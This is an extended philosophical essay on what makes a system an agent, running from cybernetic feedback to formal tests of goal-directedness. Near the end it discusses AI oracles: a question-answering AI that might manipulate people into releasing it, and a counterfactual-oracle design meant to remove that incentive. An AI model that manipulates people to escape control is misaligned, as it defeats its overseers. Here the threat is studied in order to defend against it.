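*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic attempt to define purpose for both animals and machines. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. Such a predictor is only an observer until someone uses its forecasts to aim a gun.

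Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, ignoring how the object works inside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target behaves purposefully. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

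"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour guided by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement, so the strike is purposeful but not teleological. Some feedback is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to.

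This makes purpose compatible with ordinary causation. The torpedo responds to its present error, so a future hit doesn't have to cause its movements.

Feedback can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a glass. If each correction covers half the remaining distance, the hand is 5 centimetres away after one correction and 2.5 after two. If each correction moves the hand two and a half times the remaining distance, it lands 15 centimetres to the left and then 22.5 to the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine that overshoots like this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

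The weak point in their definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". They admit it is vague, but reply that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and her muscles then contract in the right order without her choosing each contraction. This may be true, but it appeals to what happens inside her, which their method was supposed to leave out.

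### Acting on beliefs and goals

List and Pettit's account does look inside. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their three conditions for an intentional agent:

1. It has representational states, which encode how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
3. It has the capacity to act on its surroundings under the guidance of both kinds of state, pursuing its goals in the light of what it believes.

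List believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some, so he goes to the kitchen. The first two conditions, having beliefs and having desires, correspond to the two directions of fit. The third is that the system acts on the basis of both. None of the three requires the system to represent itself.

Pettit adds that an agent has to pursue its goal across circumstances that vary more than the sun's angle does. Otherwise, a sunflower that keeps turning towards the sun would be an agent. The bottle robot qualifies because it adjusts to objects of different shapes and sizes in different places.

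Pettit applies the same test to groups. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but they aren't a group agent, because nothing about how they are organised determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for dealing with new situations. Pettit doesn't say exactly how much flexibility a system needs, so it is hard to classify a thermostat, which copes with any weather but only by switching a boiler.

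### Whose goals they are

The bottle robot's goal came from its builders. Some philosophers think a genuine agent must have goals of its own, and they look for the origin of such goals in very simple organisms. Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that starting instead with human intentional action makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start with living cells and set three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell makes its own membrane, while a gas stays together only because it is in a container.

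The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is that the system itself must regulate how it interacts with its environment. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the cat regulates the interaction. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with small wing movements. The agent also doesn't have to be in control the whole time. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips, but the diver caused her fall by pushing off.

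The third condition is normativity, which means the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard the system itself generates. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't directed at anything by that person's own standards.

Barandiaran and colleagues think that one kind of organisation can meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep it going. A bacterium that swims towards food has this organisation. If it fails to find food, the network breaks down, so finding food is good for the bacterium whatever anyone else thinks. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) contrasts the goals of such systems with equilibria. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there without doing anything, whereas a bacterium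 has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

This explains how something can matter to a system without a designer. But people often act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the processes a system maintains need not be biological, since their account also allows for networks of habits or brain activity. A hunger striker may be sustaining her commitments while harming her body. But if any process can count, it is hard to think of an act that doesn't help to maintain one.

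Where a goal came from also seems to be a separate question from how a system pursues it. Two torpedoes with the same sensors and steering would control their course the same way, even if engineers had built one and the other had evolved.

### A map with the walker marked on it

Ismael gives self-representation a larger role than the other three accounts do. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) describes a mind as a collection of loops that connect sensing to movement. The lower loops organise themselves without central control. Human minds add a "superloop", which combines information from the separate senses into a single model of the world and marks the person's own place in it. The mind also uses this loop to represent goals explicitly and consider strategies for reaching them. Elsewhere, Ismael describes this addition as a step from self-organisation to self-governance.

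She compares the superloop to a ship's navigational crew, who decide where the ship goes but don't supervise everything that happens below deck. She also compares it to a walker using a map on which a red dot marks the walker's position. The map itself stays the same wherever the walker is, because it keeps facts about the terrain separate from facts about the walker. The walker needs both kinds of facts to plan a route.

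A train passenger can also watch a dot on her phone move towards Berlin, though she has no control over where the train goes. Besides the dot, the walker has a destination, a way of comparing routes, and the ability to walk the one she chooses. The self-model makes her planning much more effective, but she could watch the dot without planning anything.

Simpler control doesn't need the dot. A bacterium swimming towards food registers only whether the food concentration is rising or falling. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movements through space.

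### Six cases

The four accounts differ on which systems have a purpose or act as agents. The table applies them to six cases, including some that their proponents don't discuss. The last case is a person who forms plans but can't move any muscle, even to blink.

| | Rosenblueth and colleagues: purposeful behaviour? | List and Pettit: acts on beliefs and goals? | Barandiaran and colleagues: regulates its exchanges by its own norms? | Ismael: steers by a model that includes itself? |
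|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling downhill | no, it supplies no energy | no | no | no |
| Thermostat with a boiler | yes, by feedback | barely | no, its owner sets the norm | no |
| Swimming bacterium | yes, without prediction | doubtful | yes | no |
| Chess program | yes, with prediction | yes | no, losing doesn't harm it | partly, since it tracks its own pieces |
| IGNUS | its body may show it | no, it has no goals for its body | its body may, but the observing mind doesn't | no, it has the model but doesn't steer |
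| Paralysed planner | no, she doesn't move | she has both but can't act on them | inside her body, but not towards her surroundings | she has the model and plans but can't steer |

The IGNUS is a problem for any account based only on behaviour. Price gives its body a human range of behaviour, so the body might carry a glass of water to its mouth and correct its aim on the way. Someone watching would see the same thing as when Ben has a drink. They would have to look inside the IGNUS to find that the observing mind had no part in selecting the movement.

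The paralysed planner has the opposite problem. Suppose that this planner, Ruth, is deciding what to tell her sister if doctors find a way for Ruth to communicate. She could ask for the radio or complain about the nurse, and she decides on the radio because a complaint might upset her sister. She has information, goals and a way of selecting among options by their effects, and lacks only a way to turn her selection into movement.

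Suppose a surgeon implants a device that lets Ruth move a cursor by trying to move her hand. Once she learns to use it, she can ask for the radio, as she had already decided to do. If the surgeon gave an IGNUS the same device, activity in its brain might move the cursor too, but the cursor would only be one more thing for it to predict. Without goals and a way of selecting among options, the IGNUS would have nothing to write.

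Ruth therefore has an agent's organisation but can't intervene in the world around her, so strictly speaking she fails List's third condition. One could still say that she has the capacity but no way to exercise it, like a pianist without a piano. She may also be an agent in her own thinking, since she can choose to go over a poem or add up a bill.

The paralysis does limit what she can decide. If she knows she can't lift her arm, she can't take lifting it now to be up to her, so she can't make a Decision about it in Price's sense. But she can settle what she would do if she could move, and her reasons for that plan would be the same kind as Ben's reasons for going to a party.

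### Whether a good regulator must be a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title, which suggests that control requires something like a world model.

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states with fixed probabilities, and a regulator whose response can depend on the state. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

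H = -Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. H is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose it is equally likely to be 10 or 30 degrees outside, and a machine can change the temperature of the air it lets into a room by -10, +10 or +30 degrees. If it adds 10 on cold days and subtracts 10 on hot ones, the room is always at 20 degrees and H is 0. If it instead tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to add or subtract 10, and still subtracts 10 on hot days, the room is at 20 degrees three quarters of the time and at 0 degrees the rest, and H is about 0.81.

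The proof generalises this. If a regulator's responses to the same state lead to different outcomes, it could lower H by always producing the outcome that is more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, a regulator that used only one of them would be simpler. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has a single response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

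This notion of a model requires very little. The mapping can give every state the same response, as a thick cellar wall does when it keeps out both heat and cold. The measure of success is also odd, because a machine that added 30 degrees on cold days and 10 on hot ones would keep the room at an unbearable 40 degrees, and H would still be 0. The theorem doesn't cover regulators that are only good enough, or how a regulator detects what state the system is in.

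Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, mention Braitenberg vehicles as apparent counterexamples. These simple machines, described by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, have sensors connected directly to their motors. One may seem to chase a lamp, though it contains nothing that anyone would ordinarily call a model. Horibe and Suzuki also cite recent mathematical work that lets an observer interpret even these vehicles as having a model, but they point out that this work starts from a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one arises.

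Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that everything with a model is a regulator. A barometer's needle has one position for each air pressure, so it has the kind of mapping they call a model, but it doesn't regulate the pressure.

### What capable agents must have learned

Two newer results use a more substantial notion of a model. In the first, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions as its environment changes.

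Imagine an ice-cream seller who decides each morning how much stock to take to the beach. Hot days bring crowds, so she can do well without knowing whether the heat or the crowd drives her sales. Then the town holds a festival on a cold day, or closes the beach road on a hot one. If she knows about each change and still stocks nearly the right amount, her choices must reflect what causes what.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of such changes, one can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from its decisions. If it always does as well as possible, the recovered model is exact in almost all environments. They assume that the decision affects the agent's payoff but not the relevant facts about the environment, just as the seller's stock doesn't affect the weather. They also assume that the best decision differs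 between some of the environments.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must be good at reaching a wide range of goals that take several steps.

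In their proof, the agent chooses between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and an agent will push it ten times, closing it whenever it opens. The agent can aim for at most two openings or for more than two, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. More than two openings has a probability of about 0.62, so a competent agent chooses that. If the choice is between at most three and more than three, it should choose at most three, which has a probability of about 0.65. An onlooker who sees the agent switch can infer that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. Longer series of pushes narrow this range.

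Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't have to contain as much information. An agent that has one push to get through either of two doors needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open.

According to both results, competence of a certain kind requires information about the environment. Neither result requires a self-model, since the onlooker recovers how the environment works, not how the agent chooses. The results also don't show that the agent consults a model before it acts, because the information could be spread across an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation.

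In the 2024 paper, Richens and Everitt also show something close to a converse, that the causal model and the payoffs together are enough to work out the best decisions. But the payoffs aren't part of the causal model, and someone still has to do the calculation and act on the result. For example, an IGNUS could know exactly how often the sticky door opens without ever trying to get through it.

### A loop without a self-model

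Horibe and Suzuki give self-reference a central role in agency, but use the term differently from Ismael. In their account, a system compresses its many small-scale states, such as the states of the molecules in a cell, into a few large-scale quantities. They call this internal coarse-graining. Those quantities then constrain what the small parts do, which they call downward causation, without supposing any new physical force. Together, the two processes form a "self-referential loop".

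In a swimming bacterium, the level of a signalling protein summarises a great deal of chemistry and constrains how the bacterium's flagella turn. In their view, a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, has only half the loop, because the angle of its arms constrains the steam valve by direct physical coupling, without compressing information. One could object that the angle does compress information, because it reduces the motion of the whole engine to a single quantity.

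An agent also has to generate its own constraints in the course of maintaining itself. Horibe and Suzuki accept that large language models have the loop, but they deny that these models are agents, since engineers chose the objectives that shaped them. Bacteria, by contrast, are minimal agents. *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by turning down its genes for respiration, because in its natural surroundings a shortage of oxygen usually follows. When experimenters reversed this pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between temperature and those genes.

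That experiment is weak evidence for the distinction. The connection weakened over generations as the environment favoured some bacteria over others, and no single bacterium had to revise its own goals. Training also changes a network according to how well it meets a standard it didn't choose. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's regulation keeps it alive, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require.

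The loop can exist without a self-model. The protein level affects what the bacterium does next, but it doesn't have to represent the bacterium, and it certainly doesn't represent the bacterium's own acts of representing. "Self-referential" here means roughly that a system's states in turn affect the system.

Horibe and Suzuki do include something closer to self-prediction. Their system anticipates its next large-scale state, but it can end up in a different one. They call the difference between the two states the internal gap, and the system uses it to correct itself. For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar will turn back if the concentration becomes high enough to harm it. They argue that agency can persist when correction fails, as when illness leaves a person without the energy for what her body is preparing to do. By that standard, Ruth's paralysis wouldn't stop her from being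 an agent.

An IGNUS also anticipates what its body will do next, but when it is wrong, it changes its prediction. The bacterium instead swims the other way, so its anticipated state works as a goal, even though it knows far less about itself than an IGNUS does.

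## How to tell whether a system is an agent

The body of an IGNUS may carry a glass of water to its mouth just as Ben's does, so someone watching them drink can't tell which has the organisation that Price thinks agency requires. To find out, that person may have to experiment on them or look inside. There may also be less to discover than Price supposes, if calling something an agent is partly a choice about how to describe it.

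### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we rely on what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

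The standard objection to counting a system as an agent whenever its behavior fits a goal is that too many things would qualify. A falling stone behaves as it would if it wanted to reach the ground. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) add in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

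Dennett's defenders can reply that these descriptions don't help anyone predict anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that a stone's desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws do, and once we have them the desire adds nothing. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

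The network can play at a high level without searching through possible continuations, so the intentional stance can be very useful even for a system that only reacts to the position on the board. The stance's usefulness therefore doesn't show that a system has thick agency, which requires choosing actions based on their expected results.

### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" in their sense is a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an "agent" is described by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. The calculation runs:

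1. List the possible devices and the possible agents, and give each a weight.
2. Find the probability of the observed behaviour under each device, and take the weighted average, D.
3. Do the same for the agents to get A.
4. If the two kinds of explanation were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

One test of this approach uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses, which makes the probability that it was an agent about 0.999. When it ran in circles for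 25 steps, the device hypotheses were much more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. A device was the more probable explanation until Orseau and colleagues included agents that can change their minds among the hypotheses. The result depends on which hypotheses are included. They accept this and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a related comparison. They generate policies in two ways, one more goal-directed than the other, and divide a policy's probability under the more goal-directed method by its probability under the other.

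Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two problems for Orseau and colleagues' calculation. If a system makes only a single yes/no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The calculation also considers only what a system actually does, so it may treat an accident as evidence of a goal, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

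### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

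Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left now gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the new ice will switch to the left.

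A change in behaviour isn't enough by itself, since a puddle also behaves differently when the floor changes. The formal definition therefore adds two checks, which involve cutting effects off:

- To find out whether the mouse's movement is a decision, the experimenter arranges that it no longer affects anything downstream, and lets the mouse learn this. If the movement is a decision, the mouse stops adapting it to changes in the ice or the cheese.
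- To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, she cuts off the effects of each candidate. If the mouse's position no longer made any difference to whether it got cheese, it would stop caring about the ice. Position is therefore only a means, and cheese is the goal.

By this test, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the learned policy usually can't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight,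 because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

The test requires the system to learn about the change, but it isn't always clear what counts as learning. The mouse can learn about the ice by slipping on it. A programmer could tell the sliding-tile puzzle solver that two of its wires are now swapped, and it would pick different slides. An engineer might claim to have "told" the thermostat about the cooler by reversing its switch, but she would have done the adapting herself.

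### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues sort the parts of a situation into ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanisms", such as how the ice works, without defining the difference. One can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the distinction and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they calculate as follows:

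1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This describes a system that pursues the goal with a given competence and is otherwise unpredictable.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

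They measure accuracy by the average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so the score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) - ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure isn't random either. A system that can't affect an outcome scores 0 for goals that concern only that outcome. Ruth, the paralysed planner, would therefore score 0 for any goal that concerns only the room around her.

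Easy goals produce low scores because doing well at them is weak evidence of trying. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four and measured a system that reached it as well as possible. Its score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When they searched for other goals that might fit its behavior, the score stayed above 30, because the system always headed for the nearest target squares and so its goal seemed to be reaching those squares specifically.

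The score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore tell us little. They recommend treating a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the variables didn't include the system's goal.

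A high score can mislead too. Suppose Clara's angel predicts a walk every day because she has always walked, and Clara, who unknowingly does whatever it predicts, always walks. The angel then scores 0.69 for the goal of making Clara walk, although it doesn't care how she travels. An intervention is a better test. If walking began to damage Clara's knees, an angel that cared about her health would switch to predicting the tram, while this one would go on predicting walks. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones.

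### Reading beliefs and goals into the machinery

All these tests rely on observing a system from outside. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume we already know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions.

Suppose a machine has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 when a sensor sees a red ball, and goes down by 1 when it sees a black one. Someone draws balls, replacing each one, from either urn A, in which 70% of the balls are red, or urn B, in which 30% are. We can read a count of n as the belief that the odds in favour of urn A are (7/3)ⁿ to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, each red ball should multiply those odds by 7/3, and raising the counter by 1 does that. A count of 1 then stands for a 0.7 probability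 that the balls come from urn A, and a count of 2 for about 0.84. Reading a count of 2 as 0.75 would be inconsistent.

A system that passes this part of the test is a Bayesian reasoner, in Biehl and Virgo's terms. They say it is not yet an agent, because it has no goal and no actions that could achieve one. To add these, they use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem that specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what the system observes, and a reward. A system can be interpreted as solving the problem if its beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires and its outputs are always the best ones given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the system and the problem, taken together, an agent.

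This is close to Price's distinction between a spectator and an agent, but the second part of the test is easy to pass. Suppose the machine also has a display, which shows "A" when the count is above 0 and "B" when it is below. We can then interpret the machine as solving the problem of guessing the urn correctly. We could also interpret it as believing that red balls are more common in urn B and wanting to guess wrong, which would fit its workings just as well.

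Biehl and Virgo ask only whether a system's beliefs and actions are consistent, so its model can be false. The reward need not exist outside the interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs, which influences nothing in the real world, can have an interpretation in which it influences the hidden states. Ruth could pass at least that part of the test, but so might a machine that had never been organised to act.

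Two later papers continue this work, which Virgo and Simon McGregor also pursue under the name "as-if" agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, whose behaviour is partly random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) returns to behaviour that an outsider can observe, without referring to internal states.

### A forecaster that allows for its own influence

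If a machine that displays its best guess can count as an agent, a radio station that forecasts traffic jams might count as one too. Suppose the chance of a jam on the ring road after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p. The accurate forecast is then about 0.53. If a bypass opens and takes some of the traffic, so that f(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p, the accurate forecast falls to 0.4, and a station that knows about the bypass will lower its figure. Any given forecast now leads to a different chance of a jam, and the station has adapted to that change, as the short definition from Kenton and colleagues requires.

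But the bypass lowers the chance of a jam by 0.2 whatever the station announces, so even a station without listeners would lower its forecast from 0.8 to 0.6. Changing how strongly drivers react would be more relevant. For example, changing the reaction to f(p) = 0.8 - 0.3p moves the accurate forecast to about 0.62, and a station has to account for its own influence to work this out. Yet the strength of that influence is also a fact about the world, which an observer could track as it tracks the weather. So the short definition would make a self-referential observer an agent simply for being right about its own effects.

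The checks that cut off effects can separate the possibilities. Imagine three stations, all of which know exactly how drivers react:

- The calculating station solves p = f(p) and announces the answer.
- The paid station gets more money the closer its figure is to the actual chance of a jam, which its owner estimates from many mornings. It compares possible announcements and chooses the one that should pay best.
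- The steering station wants fewer jams. It announces 1, because that keeps the most drivers at home.

The table shows how each would respond to the bypass under different conditions.

| When the bypass opens | Calculating station | Paid station | Steering station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else is normal | 0.53 to 0.4 | 0.53 to 0.4 | stays at 1 |
| Drivers can't hear the forecast | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.6 | no reason to prefer any figure |
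| The pay is the same for every forecast | 0.53 to 0.4 | no reason to change | stays at 1 |

The original change gives almost the reverse of the right answer about which stations are trying to influence traffic, because the steering station doesn't react and the other two do. Making drivers perverse, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, could expose the steering station. It would then announce 0 instead of 1, provided drivers could hear it.

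Fixing the pay distinguishes the other two stations. The paid station changes its forecast only when the change brings in more money, so its announcement is a decision. The calculating station keeps adjusting its figure even when nothing depends on the figure, as an observer would. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning, where one part of a system, the "critic", predicts how much reward each action will bring. They model the critic as trying to make its predictions match the actual reward, and their procedure classifies it as a decision-maker with that goal.

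A conscientious forecaster is harder to classify. She might compare possible figures and choose the most accurate one for its own sake, so she would ignore the change in pay just as the calculating station does. To test her, an experimenter would have to make accuracy independent of her choice by ensuring that any figure she announced would come true, and tell her so. If the bypass then opened, she would have no reason to lower her forecast, though she might do so out of habit. It would probably be easier to examine how she produces her forecast and see whether she compares figures at all.

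All three stations use correct information about their own influence. The calculating station uses it to describe the traffic, the paid station to earn money and the steering station to reduce jams. We therefore can't tell whether a station is an agent from how accurately it predicts its own effects.

### Whether the answer depends on the frame

The paid station counts as a decision-maker only if the modeller includes its pay. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. If the model includes the designer's blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is classified as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is classified as a decision aimed at correct readings. The second result is odd, since a thermometer only registers the temperature, but Kenton and colleagues find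 it reasonable because somebody decided to produce a thermometer of that kind.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency in general is relative to a frame. They start from the account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent must have a boundary, and there are usually several reasonable places to draw it.
2. It must be the source of its own actions, but whether it is depends on which causal variables one includes.
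3. It must have a goal. Some goal fits any behaviour, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. It must adapt to its inputs, but one first has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting.
5. Each of these choices is arbitrary, and together they make up a frame.
6. So whether a system is an agent depends on an arbitrary choice of frame.

For the first premise, Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. This is plausible, but moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about. The answer may differ between an IGNUS's whole body and its observing mind because they are different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

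The thermometer supports the second premise. The two modellers don't contradict each other, though, because one uses the thermometer to represent the result of following a blueprint, and the other uses it to represent the designer's choice as well.

The third premise has a mathematical basis. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system does, since no action is then better than any other. Observing the system for longer won't rule this out, so they have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler goals.

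One example for the fourth premise is someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Her behaviour changes with the weather, but the rule she follows does not. Whether she adapts has a definite answer once we specify a change in behaviour or a change in the rule.

These premises give us good reason to think that we have to make some choices before we can say whether a system is an agent. The fifth premise adds that these choices are arbitrary, which doesn't follow from there being more than one option. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Someone who wants to know when the passenger will reach Berlin has a good reason to measure his speed relative to the track, and can't choose what that speed is.

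People can have good reasons for choosing a frame for agency too. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables that they know how to measure and change, and that represent things they care about. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The frame in which a stone wants to reach the ground is poor by that standard. Abel and colleagues also describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work.

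A choice of frame can hide a difference between two systems without removing it. Suppose a researcher could switch off the part of Ben that compares drinks, and the observing mind of an IGNUS. Ben would no longer pick the glass he prefers, but the body of the IGNUS would go on drinking as before, or more steadily if the mind's predictions had been upsetting it. A model that included only hands and glasses would omit this difference, but the experiment would still have the same result.

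## Machine predictors that influence what they predict

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, want forecasts from a very capable machine without the dangers of one that pursues goals. Their plan depends on whether a system built only to predict would remain a mere observer once it modeled itself and people acted on its forecasts.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are more than predictors. Developers first train them to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs based on their results, and connect them to tools for running programs or browsing the web. So the question mainly concerns models that have only been pretrained and systems designed not to have goals.

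### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that it can still affect the world through its answers. They assume the worst, which is that the oracle maximises its reward, is arbitrarily clever, and could find an answer that would get people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

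1. Someone asks for a number, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the profit it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating people, because its answer can influence them only when the reward is already zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world does not influence the oracle's reward.

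The drawback is that the forecasts people read describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors read it, a company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network's target is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would still be correct when published, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

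People could also undermine the design by asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might then predict what would happen if they read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the counterfactual oracle picks answers for the reward they bring, so it isn't a spectator. It resembles the paid traffic station on a morning when drivers can't hear the forecast. The station still decides what to announce, but it has no reason to consider how the forecast would affect traffic.

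### A predictor with no place for itself

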